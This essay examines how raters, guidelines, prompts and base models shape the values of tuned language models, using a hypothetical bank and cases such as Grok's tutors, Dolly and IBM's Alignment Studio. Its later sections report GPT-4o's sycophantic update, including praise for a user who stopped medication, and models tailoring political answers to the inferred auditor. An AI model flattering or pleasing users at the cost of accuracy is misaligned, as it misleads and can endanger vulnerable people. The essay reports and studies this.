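Rest, shuffled items and repeated ratings can reveal when a handler is tired or inconsistent, but not when she makes the same mistake as all her colleagues. Suppose the bank's handlers learned years ago that admitting fault encourages customers to claim more compensation. They now mark down every reply that admits fault, even when the bank's payment system failed. They agree with one another and give the same ratings a month later, and new colleagues soon rate the same way.

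Organizational bias is a skew that people in one company share, and adding more raters from that company doesn't remove it. It is easy to confuse with other causes of bad ratings.

| Cause | At the bank | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A handler misreads a date | More ratings |
| Individual prejudice | One handler dislikes customers who write in capitals | More handlers |
| Organizational bias | All the handlers expect an admission of fault to cost money | Raters from outside the bank |
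| Company policy | A manager tells raters to mark down admissions of fault | A decision to change the guidelines |

Policy differs from organizational bias because somebody decided on it. When Google told its staff to give a thumbs-down to legal advice from Bard, they could read the instruction and argue with it. The idea at the bank that admissions of fault are dangerous will probably go unreviewed because nobody decided on it. A policy can also become a bias if staff keep following it after the company withdraws it.

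### Bias, spread and the number of raters

Suppose raters score replies and each reply has a correct score. Let b be a group's shared bias, which is how far its members' scores are from the correct one on average. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual scores around the group's own average. If the members rate independently, the expected squared error of the average of n scores is

b² + σ²/n

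Adding raters shrinks the second term and leaves the first as it was.

In a hypothetical case, the bank's handlers score replies that admit fault 0.5 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Crowd workers know less about complaints, so their standard deviation is 1.5. But they score these replies only 0.1 points too low on average, because they have never worried about compensation claims.

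| Raters per reply | Squared error, staff | Squared error, crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 2.260 |
| 5 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.385 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.235 |
| 100 | 0.260 | 0.033 |

A panel of staff has a lower error than a panel of the same number of crowd workers if there are five raters or fewer, but a higher error if there are six or more. Ten crowd workers have a lower error than any number of staff, because the staff's error never falls below 0.25. A panel of three staff and three crowd workers has an error of 0.361, lower than six raters of either kind would have.

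The bank would not detect the handlers' shared bias from the usual reliability statistics. If the true quality of these replies has a standard deviation of 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.50 for a single handler and 0.31 for a single crowd worker. The handlers look better however many raters the bank plans to use, because a bias that lowers the ratings of all these replies equally does not affect the correlation.

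A reward model pools ratings of similar replies, so collecting one rating for each of 40 replies to similar complaints works somewhat like collecting 40 ratings for one complaint. Training averages out much of the random error but keeps the shared bias, so the first row of the table may not apply to a company even if it collects only one rating per reply. General strictness would cancel out in preference training, but the handlers' bias doesn't, because it lowers the ratings of replies that admit fault relative to replies that don't.

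The formula also assumes an agreed target. A rater can check the payment record to see whether a reply gives the right reason for a fee, but no payment record shows whether the bank should admit fault before it investigates. A customer, a compliance officer and the ombudsman might each consider a different score correct, so the handlers' bias could be 0.5 by one standard and zero by another. Where the target is the staff's own judgment, as it was for Bridgewater's investors, their shared bias is zero by definition.

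### Who gets hired and who stays

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the best-known account of why colleagues resemble each other. People apply to organizations that suit them (attraction), managers hire applicants who seem to fit (selection), and employees who don't fit tend to leave (attrition). In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested the idea on personality questionnaires from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organizations. Managers in the same organization had more similar personalities than chance would predict.

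That supports the general idea, but even a slight resemblance is detectable in a sample that large. Data from a single point in time also can't separate the effects of attraction, selection and attrition, and people with similar personalities may still disagree about which reply to a customer is better.

*Hiring Algorithms* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2019) draws on seven months of observation in the human-resources department of MultiCo, a pseudonym for a European multinational where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee posts. MultiCo was introducing an AI system that assessed applicants through online games. In a pilot, over 350 trainee candidates and 40 top-performing employees took the assessments. The managers who assessed candidates tended to choose extraverts, although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee.

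MultiCo's HR managers took this as proof that the assessors were biased, and it does look like a preference that many managers shared without deciding to. But the company had identified its top performers from their appraisal scores, so the pilot compared the opinions of one group of managers with those of another. If the managers who wrote the appraisals undervalued extraverts, the assessors may have been right.

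The system then scored each applicant by how closely they matched the top performers. These scores replaced MultiCo's earlier online tests in the first round, while managers still assessed candidates in later rounds and made the final decision. So the assessors' shared preference stayed in the process, and whatever preferences lay behind the appraisals now also affected which trainee applicants across Europe reached the later rounds. One HR manager hoped the system would bring "diversity of thought", but choosing applicants who resemble 40 existing employees seems more likely to reduce it.

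HR at MultiCo had set a fixed score threshold for rejecting applicants but later departed from it, and managers overruled the system's assessments. In a two-year study published in 2021, the same three researchers followed developers who were building a hiring system at a large international organization. The developers meant to exclude domain experts from the process but ended up combining the experts' judgment with machine learning. Working with the system made the developers and the experts think about how they reached their conclusions. MultiCo's senior managers also welcomed the finding about extraverts, so employees can recognize a shared bias once someone shows them data that contradicts it.

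### Training, deference and familiar customers

Colleagues who start out different may still learn the same habits. If one experienced handler trained everyone on the complaints team, the team can keep making her mistakes after she leaves the bank. Training doesn't always make people alike, though. The insurance underwriters whose premiums typically differed by 55% had the same employer and the same guidelines. A company's underwriters can also disagree widely and still set premiums that are too high on average.

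When raters defer to a manager, their majority vote can become less accurate even if no individual rater does. Suppose five handlers each judge 80% of replies correctly, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong on 5.8% of replies. Now suppose each handler adopts their manager's verdict on a random half of the replies, and she is also right 80% of the time. Each handler is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now wrong on 14.3% of replies, because the manager's mistakes lead several handlers to make the same error.

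Employees also know some customers much better than others. Suppose a fault at the bank affects 200 confident customers and 800 hesitant ones, and 40% of the confident customers complain but only 5% of the hesitant ones do. The complaint handlers hear from 80 confident customers and 40 hesitant ones, so two-thirds of the people they deal with come from a fifth of those affected. The handlers may sincerely conclude that customers know their rights and like brisk replies. Branch staff might conclude the opposite, so this kind of bias can be specific to a department rather than shared across the company.

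### Prompts and examples written by staff

Even an unbiased panel can rate only responses to the prompts it receives. If the bank draws its prompts from last year's complaints, the hesitant customers are also missing from those, and replacing the handlers with outside raters won't add them. Someone has to collect prompts from customers who didn't complain.

Databricks faced a version of this problem in March and April 2023, when its employees wrote about 15,000 instructions and answers to train its Dolly model. Databricks ran an internal contest to encourage them, and Search Engine Journal reports that the tasks fell into seven categories, including brainstorming, classification and creative writing. The employees wrote examples instead of rating answers, so they influenced both what people would ask the model and how it would answer.

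In the dataset's documentation, Databricks warned that the data probably reflected its employees' interests and choice of words, and that its employees did not represent the world's population. Chief executive Ali Ghodsi made the same point in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), describing close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries who were mostly male and included "very few doctors, very few musicians".

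Databricks may have narrowed the data further by telling employees in the contest to answer other people's questions only when they could reasonably expect to get them right. This should reduce errors, but in a company with few doctors it would also leave many medical questions unanswered. The 40 countries probably added some cultural variety but much less variety in occupation. Databricks' warning describes who wrote the data but doesn't measure how that changed Dolly's answers. The employees' influence is also hard to isolate because some examples used passages from Wikipedia, and the underlying model had learned from a large collection of web text.

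Other companies may soon use their employees' contributions even more broadly. According to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026), Musk told employees that SpaceX would train its Grok chatbot on internal data, including their contributions. Rocket engineers' documents could be excellent training material for engineering but still give a model odd habits when it writes to customers.

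### xAI's tutors and Grok's politics

Grok's developer, xAI, gave its raters openly political instructions. In 2025 Business Insider reported on xAI's documents for its "AI tutors", who rate and correct Grok's answers. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi*, the documents told tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Tutors were to stop Grok from pushing its own opinion on users, but also to reject answers that found merit on both sides of a debate when only one side had any. One worker told Business Insider that the tutors' training seemed to filter out people who disagreed.

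Most of this is policy rather than organizational bias, since someone at xAI chose to write it down. But the rule about debates left tutors to decide which debates have only one reasonable side, and a shared political outlook would affect those decisions. If the worker was right about the training, the tutors who remained would also tend to share such an outlook, and rewriting the documents wouldn't change it. One person's impression is weak evidence for that. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit alleging that xAI fired an engineer who had repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias. He was not a tutor, and this is only an allegation. But if companies do dismiss such people, they lose the employees most likely to point out a shared bias.

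It is hard to tell from Grok's answers what the tutors' ratings did, because xAI also steers Grok with system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under the system prompts xAI had used at different times. By July 11, 2025, xAI's changes had moved more than half the answers to the right. About a third had moved to the left, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

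A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If both versions used the same underlying model, the tutors' ratings shaped both equally and can't explain the difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, quotes an expert who also blamed a new system prompt for Grok's rightward turn that month. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that Grok 4 frequently looked up Musk's position on a topic before it responded, which gave the model another source of opinions.

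Grok still differs from its competitors in more recent tests. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 political role-play scenarios and had three AI judges score them from −100 (most conservative values) to 100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, which is not statistically different from zero, while the other seven averaged between 24.8 and 38.6. But zero is a poor definition of neutral here, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced response an average of 15.5. Relative to that score, Grok was about 23 points to the right, and the others were between 9 and 23 points to the left. One balanced response is a rough benchmark, though probably a better one than zero.

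Grok's slant also depends on the user. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics and then ask whether abortion should be legal. Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its other answers averaged about 4 with strongly liberal users and almost 0 with strongly conservative ones. Grok 3, by contrast, had adapted to users on both sides. This change barely shows in the overall average, which counts refusals as 5 and was 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3.

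Timoneda reached Grok through its programming interface, where the prompts for the public chatbot on X probably don't apply. That makes training a more likely cause of this slant than of the July 2025 shifts. But training includes much more than the tutors' ratings, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a behavior. To isolate the tutors' effect, xAI would have to train the same model on ratings from a different group of people and compare the results.

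### The case for consistency

A company may reasonably prefer raters who share a bias over raters whose biases differ. Customers with the same complaint should get the same answer, whichever handler's ratings the model learned from. At MultiCo, the HR team came to see consistency as part of fairness, because it let them compare applicants to different programs in different places equally.

Shared bias is also easier to correct than random error. If the bank learns that its handlers score replies that admit fault 0.5 points too low, it can add 0.5 to those scores. The squared error of a five-person average then falls from 0.45 to 0.20. Correcting the crowd workers' bias would only reduce the squared error of their average from 0.46 to 0.45, because nearly all of it comes from the spread of their scores. The handlers are therefore much better raters, provided the bank knows the size of their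 bias and it doesn't change.

However, the bank can't measure the bias from the handlers alone, and while it stays hidden, it harms the same customers every time. Suppose the assistant handles 10% of complaints badly. If its mistakes are random, a customer who writes again will probably get a good reply. If it always mishandles payment failures, writing again won't help, and handlers who share the bias will see nothing wrong with the replies.

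How much this matters depends on the subject. The bank's letters can open with "Dear" or "Hello", and almost any shared choice is better than a mixture. The same goes for much of a house style, where customers lose little if the staff's taste is unusual. The argument for consistency is much weaker when a reply tells a customer whether she is owed money, because there the shared answer can be wrong. (Whether a company may choose its own values is a further question.)

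### Outside panels

The most direct test for shared bias is to have people from outside the company rate the same replies. They should see the same information as the handlers, with customers' names removed, and they shouldn't know which answers the handlers preferred. If the two groups' ratings differ, the bank still has to find out whether employment or expertise explains the difference. Comparing handlers with crowd workers can't show this, because those groups differ in both employment and expertise.

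Comparing four groups of raters can distinguish between the explanations. The invented figures below show the share of raters in each group who prefer the reply that admits fault.

| Raters | If employment explains the difference | If expertise explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's complaint handlers | 40% | 40% |
| Bank staff with no expertise in complaints | 40% | 65% |
| Former ombudsman's investigators | 65% | 40% |
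| Crowd workers | 65% | 65% |

The figures for the handlers and the crowd workers are the same in both columns, so only the other two groups can show the bank which explanation is right. With 100 independent choices per group, the margin of error on a difference of this size is about 13 percentage points. A hundred choices from five people are not fully independent, so the bank should recruit more raters and give each of them fewer items. It could also show its rating guidelines to half of the outsiders. If that half then chooses as the handlers do, the guidelines are a likely source of the skew, and the bank can change them.

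An outside panel has biases too, so it should be varied. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four AI models to judge the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians. One article in each pair came from Wikipedia and the other from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. All four models, including Grok itself, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. But on a scale of bias from 0 to 2, the difference was 0.24 points in the ratings by Anthropic's Claude and 0.04 in Grok's. Using Grok alone would have given the right direction but only about a sixth of the gap in Claude's ratings. The researchers had not yet compared the models' ratings with human ones.

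The bank should also compare the ratings by type of complaint, since biases in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If the handlers score half the replies 0.5 points too high and the other half 0.5 points too low, their average bias is zero, but the squared bias on every reply is 0.25. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found a similar pattern in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative politicians further right and those of the most liberal further left.

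AI models are a cheaper substitute for an outside panel, but their answers may depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, not including Grok, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. If the prompt indicates that an AI judge is working for the bank's compliance department, its ratings might similarly shift toward those that compliance officers seem likely to want.

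### What happens to customers afterward

Staff can disagree with outsiders and still be right. For example, the handlers will be right when they disagree with crowd workers who like the promise of £30 tonight. To find out whether a shared bias does harm, the bank has to look at what happens after customers receive the replies.

A bank could tune one model on its complaint handlers' ratings and another on an outside panel's, then assign each new complaint to one of the models at random. Handlers would check the drafts for false promises before sending them, and the bank would count how many customers complained again. If 10% did so with one model and 8% with the other, the bank would need about 3,200 complaints per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small company may not receive that many in a year, and would have to look for larger effects or rely on the panel.

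The choice of outcome can reintroduce the bias. MultiCo used its own appraisals to identify its top performers, and the bank would repeat that mistake if it had its handlers judge which complaints had ended well. The ombudsman's decisions are more independent, but they cover only customers who persist. Counting repeat complaints would miss customers who gave up, including many of the hesitant ones whom the handlers seldom hear from. The bank could telephone a random sample of everyone who received a reply and ask whether the problem was solved.

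## Whose values the tuned model ends up with

An outside panel can show the bank that its handlers judge replies differently from other people. That doesn't settle whether the bank is entitled to keep the difference, which depends on where the assistant's habits came from and who has a claim to decide them.

### From the base model to the customer

Suppose the finished assistant rarely admits that the bank was at fault. At least seven parties could have caused this, and the bank could check each of them.

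| Party | What they may have done | How the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Trained the original model to be cautious about blame | Give the untuned model the same complaints |
| Executives | Set a target for lower compensation payments | Compare ratings from before and after the target |
| Guideline authors | Told raters to prefer replies that don't admit fault | Have similar raters judge the same pairs without that line |
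| Prompt selectors | Chose complaints in which the customer was mostly wrong | Tune a second model on a random sample of complaints |
| Raters | Learned from colleagues that admissions cost money | Have outsiders rate the same pairs |
| Adjudicators | Decided most split votes against admissions | Retrain on the original votes |
| Customers | Gave good marks to replies that sounded confident | Retrain without customer feedback |

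Engineers and project managers also influence the result, often without noticing. In the earlier example, changing the ratio of support to compliance staff reversed the assistant's style.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes a section titled "Who are we aligning to?" that lists several groups whose preferences influenced the model. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, wrote and rated answers, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied the prompts, and the customer waitlist began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks. The researchers did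 not argue that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers, so the researchers shaped the ratings through hiring as well as through their instructions. The researchers also told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions. That is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the model without the instruction.

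The paper also warns that a business customer may want something its own users don't, such as a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. The contractors couldn't see where an answer would appear, so they couldn't take such conflicts into account. The bank's handlers know who will read the reply, and they know that the bank pays when a complaint succeeds.

### What the base model brings with it

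The same ratings can produce different values in different base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models that developers had built from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score every possible one-word answer. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five about relationships, such as "love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom.

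The team found the same difference in the underlying language models. It then trained its own reward models from both families on identical data, and the difference was "surprisingly durable". *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also slightly favor text written by their own base model, whatever ratings they learned from.

One-word answers to big questions are very different from letters about overdraft fees, and newer models may have different preferences. But a bank with 200 ratings has very little data to override an inherited preference it doesn't know about.

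Later training can change a model's values, though ratings may change them less than the people who collect them expect. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training and measured whether their answers were supportive, opposed or neutral on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on written examples had the largest effect. Training on one dataset of real chats raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. DPO on a standard preference dataset then moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics the researchers tabulated.

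Bhatia and colleagues traced the difference to the training data. In standard datasets, the preferred and rejected replies usually express much the same values, so choosing between them teaches the model little about values. When the researchers built pairs whose values clearly differed, preference training did change the model's stances, and the size of the change depended on the algorithm.

At the bank, a handler who writes example replies may affect the assistant's values more than five colleagues who rate drafts. The raters matter most when one draft admits fault and the other doesn't. If both drafts avoid the subject, even a hundred careful choices will mostly teach the model about tone. However, the experiments started from models with no earlier tuning, while the bank would normally start from one that its developer had already trained to behave in a certain way. *Jamba-1.5* (2024),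 a report by the developer AI21, describes models that follow a business code of conduct by default and that companies can tune further or instruct to reflect their own values.

### What guidelines leave to the rater

Written principles reduce the rater's influence only when they settle the case. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in two public datasets of safety ratings. GPT-4o compared each pair of replies against 21 principles, one at a time. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favors a reply and none favors the other. It shows conflict if two principles favor different replies, and indifference if no principle favors either, which leaves the rater without guidance. The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs.

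Human raters also chose against the principles when the principles agreed, in 28.9% of consensus cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because Anthropic had largely let its crowd workers use their own intuitions about harm, and the 21 principles came from a different project. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. The result is better evidence that a list of admirable principles is a poor guide to a dataset unless the raters worked from that list.

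The researchers also ranked the principles by how often each one won a conflict. Reward models tuned on the ratings ordered 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from Anthropic's raters. Language models trained against those reward models differed on 44% and 71% of pairs. The raters' priorities may get lost in the last stage of training, but the researchers only asked the language models to pick between two replies and did not examine what the models wrote. The tuned Llama model also chose against the consensus in 67% of cases, which is worse than chance, so it may simply have been bad at answering the question.

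In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) points out that the labels don't show whose judgment decided a case the principles left open. Tests on fixed pairs of replies can also miss values that appear only when the model writes freely. The bank's ratings file can't show how often the assistant asks for more details, refuses to answer or sends the customer to the ombudsman, so someone has to count these in the assistant's own replies.

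### An experiment with eight models

The bank could separate three of the influences by tuning a model for every combination of two base models, two sets of guidelines and two groups of raters. It would then give all eight models the same new complaints and count the replies that admit fault. The percentages below are invented.

| Guidelines and raters | Base model 1 | Base model 2 |
|---|---|---|
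| Neutral guidelines, handlers | 40% | 50% |
| Neutral guidelines, outside experts | 60% | 70% |
| "Do not admit fault", handlers | 15% | 25% |
| "Do not admit fault", outside experts | 19% | 29% |

Changing the base model moves the result by 10 points, while changing the guidelines moves it by 33 points on average. The choice of raters makes a difference of 20 points under neutral guidelines but only 4 when the guidelines specify what to choose. The raters' influence therefore depends on the guidelines, and a manager who writes strict ones removes most of it.

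Two training runs on the same data can also give different results, so the bank should repeat at least some of the combinations. It also needs records of the influences it can't vary in an experiment. An executive's payment target, for example, might reach the model through the guidelines, the choice of complaints and the handlers' worries about their jobs, and only a dated history of each would show the connection.

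The bank may be able to look for problems more cheaply by turning the reward model into a readable rubric, as *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does with reinforcement learning. The bank could check the rubric for a penalty on admitting fault, but it would still have to find out who introduced the penalty.

### Three roles for a rater

Who should influence the model is a separate question from who did. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely decide what they want raters to do, and distinguishes three roles. As an *extension* of the designers, raters answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case. As a source of *evidence*, raters give the designers reason to believe something, which may be a fact or a community's opinion. As an *authority*, raters make choices the designers must accept because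 of who the raters are, even if the designers still think those choices are mistaken.

The roles call for different ways of running a project. Applied to the bank, Coyne's scheme looks roughly like this.

| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Does this reply suit the bank's style? | Does the fee breach the account terms? | How hard may the assistant press a customer to settle? |
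| Selection | People who judge as the managers would | People who know complaints work | A random or representative sample of those affected |
| Instructions | "Which reply best fits bank policy?" | "Given what you know, is this reply correct?" | "Should the assistant be able to send this?" |
| Checks | Gold questions with the managers' answers | Agreement among experts, and the payment record | No test of agreement with managers or with each other |
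| Aggregation | Majority vote, which managers may overrule | Majority vote for facts, percentages for community opinion | A voting rule that people can defend as fair |

Employees fit the extension role easily. They know the company's documents and what its managers want, and a manager can correct them without wronging anyone. An outside contractor can do the same work, but the company would first have to teach her what its staff already know.

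Experts fit the evidence role because people consult them for what they know. Their employer matters only if it gives them an incentive to say something else. A marketing manager's view of whether a fee breaches the account terms is poor evidence, however long she has worked at the bank.

A senior complaint handler can fill both roles, and the usual question, "Which reply is better?", leaves unclear which one she should take. She might choose the reply her manager would like or the one she believes is correct. Coyne suggests that such vague instructions partly explain why raters agree so little, and recommends a separate procedure for each quality being rated. The bank could ask her one question about style and another about accuracy, and check the two answers differently.

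Company employees and domain experts don't have authority merely because of their jobs or expertise. Coyne thinks raters can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the organization agrees to accept their decision. Neither complaint handlers nor five former ombudsman's investigators represent customers. An investigator's extensive knowledge of complaints is a reason to believe what she says about a fee, but it doesn't by itself entitle her to decide how much inconvenience a customer should put up with.

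Employees could meet Coyne's conditions if the assistant served only employees, because a random sample of staff would then represent the people it affects. Management would also have to promise to follow the sample's decision. Experts might draw authority from a professional body that the public or the law has entrusted with setting standards, but the body's authority doesn't pass to every member the bank hires.

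Mixing the roles can waste money. If the bank hires outside experts for their independent judgment and then drops everyone who fails gold questions based on the managers' answers, it pays experts' rates for the managers' opinions. If it also tells customers that independent experts trained the assistant, it commits what Coyne calls "responsibility laundering", in which responsibility appears to move to the experts while the bank keeps control.

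### IBM's business conduct guidelines

A company can also extend its managers' judgment through a written policy, with few or no raters. In *Alignment Studio*, IBM researchers Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) describe a system for this, using a chatbot for IBM employees as their example. They started from IBM's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document that contains 306 enforceable policies.

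The system has three parts. "Framers" turns the document into training examples. The team extracted summaries, questions and answers from the text, and language models expanded these into 100,000 examples. About 76,000 remained for training after the team filtered them and set aside a test set. "Instructors" tunes the model on the examples and can use separate reward models to balance competing policies. "Auditors" tests the result, partly by having people compare the tuned and untuned models and look for questions that make them break the rules.

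In one test, an employee asks what inside information about an IBM venture fund he can send his brother, who runs an AI startup. The untuned model explained what inside information is. The tuned model answered "None" and told him to consult IBM's lawyers if he had questions. The paper gives only a few such examples and no overall success rate, so it explains how the system works but gives little evidence of how well it performs.

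Written policy has an advantage over ratings because employees can read it, find out who adopted it and ask for a change. It still needs interpretation. For example, a rule against working for a competitor doesn't list the competitors, and the IBM team proposes filling such gaps with structured databases of companies, jobs and products. The team also says that models from Meta and other developers are good at producing the training examples, so IBM's rules may reach its chatbot partly through another firm's model.

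Achintalwar and colleagues argue that this kind of tuning shifts power from model providers to deployers and communities of users. Their claim that providers lose power is convincing, but whether users gain any depends on who wrote the policy, since a company can use the same tools to enforce guidelines that its users would reject.

### The argument for company control

A company can make a fairly good case for tuning the model to its own staff's preferences. The company is responsible for the product, and its staff know the company's duties and use that knowledge in their ratings. Coyne adds that a developer has an interest in how its model speaks to people on its behalf, and that when the developer clearly controls the model, somebody is responsible for any harm it does.

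The premise that the bank answers to its customers is only partly true. If the assistant wrongly refuses a £30 refund to 100 customers and ten of them challenge it, the bank pays back £300 and keeps £2,700, so it has answered for a tenth of the harm. The bank's accountability to its customers is a reason to leave the final decision with the bank, but hardly a reason to let it decide in its own favor.

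The second premise equates employment with expertise. A compliance officer knows the bank's duties well, but a new trainee may know only what her manager wants. An outside investigator may know the bank's duties to customers better than most of its staff do. xAI's tutors, who had detailed political guidelines, could, like the trainee, have known only what the company wanted.

Ratings also reflect more than knowledge of duties, such as a taste for long replies or a wish to please a manager. The third premise could hold for a particular project, but the company would have to show that it does, for example by asking raters to explain their ratings and having someone outside the team review the explanations.

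Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is too broad. Staff who know the company's duties can give good evidence of what those duties require, but that knowledge doesn't support their preferences on matters unrelated to duty, such as a wish for fewer complaints. As with the case for consistency, the company can follow its staff's taste in greetings, but it needs a further reason to follow their preferences when a reply affects what someone is owed.

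### Customers, dissenting staff and professional duties

Customers can object that they suffer from the assistant's mistakes but had no say in its values. The company can reply that the law already protects customers, that they can take their business elsewhere, and that the base model's developer has set its own limits.

Law is the best of these. It binds the bank however the bank trains its model, and in a democracy it has a stronger claim to represent customers than any panel of handlers. But enforcement often comes after the harm, and a lawful reply can still wear people down until they give up.

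Choice protects customers who know what they are choosing and can leave easily. Someone opening an account can compare banks, but a customer who wants £30 back has to deal with the bank that took it, and a job applicant has no say over the software that reads her application.

The limits the developer sets help mainly against general dangers. OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a public reference point that people can use to understand and criticize OpenAI's approach. But no developer can foresee every dispute about an overdraft, and the bank's customers didn't elect the developer either. Achintalwar and colleagues make a similar point in favor of tuning when they say that providers guard against common harms but can't cover what each industry needs.

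Another objection is that the company uses employees' judgment to train a model whose behavior they may oppose. Staff often follow policies they dislike, so the bank can fairly overrule a handler who would rather write "Hello" than "Dear". But if a compliance officer says a reply breaks the rules, simply outvoting her would discard the evidence the bank asked her for. Somebody outside the project should look at her reasons before the rating goes into the file. The bank could also excuse staff from rating items they seriously object to.

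Some employees also have duties that their employer can't cancel. A hospital may want fewer unnecessary visits, but a doctor who rates its AI assistant's replies still owes her patients an honest judgment of the risk. If she rates a warning lower because her manager wants shorter queues, her rating no longer reflects the professional knowledge that justified asking her. Professional codes can be general, and doctors sometimes present personal taste as duty, so the hospital has reason to ask which duty she means and to consult doctors elsewhere. That doesn't give it the right to overrule her on its own.

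### When users liked the wrong model

If the company shouldn't always decide, it could try to give its users what they like. OpenAI came close to this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too agreeable, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

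Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, employees with long experience of shaping model behavior, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the favorable results. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

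Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects users' reports of what the model wrote. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, and the model replied that it was proud of them. The brief also asks who at OpenAI approved the launch, which the company had not disclosed.

The episode is strong evidence against treating approval as the final test. A thumbs-up shows how someone felt about a reply at that moment, and a person who enjoys encouragement today may be worse off for it next week. In Coyne's terms, OpenAI misread what the ratings were evidence of. The company thinks the new signal, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had held sycophancy in check.

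The episode is weaker evidence for trusting experts over users. The testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Nobody has published how often testers' concerns of this kind prove groundless. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it realized, over the weekend after the launch, that something was wrong.

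OpenAI responded by promising to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when user tests look good. The bank could give its compliance officer a similar power over the assistant and require her to write down her objections so that others can check them.

### A thousand members of the public

A company could also ask people who are neither staff nor current users of the model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early method in which members of the public deliberated on an online platform about principles for a chatbot, and researchers then trained a model to follow the resulting principles.

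In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each of five to twenty sensitive prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same replies by the rules in the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements were about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

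The agreement may make the rules look somewhat better than they are. OpenAI acknowledges that the reasoning model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Participants also had to read English, and they judged replies without having to weigh one principle against another.

OpenAI's researchers and a model then turned the disagreements into proposals for new wording. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It had said in advance that changes to its highest-ranking rules were less likely, and it didn't ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. OpenAI used their views as evidence of public opinion but kept the authority to decide. That is a reasonable way to begin, as long as nobody claims that the public made the decisions.

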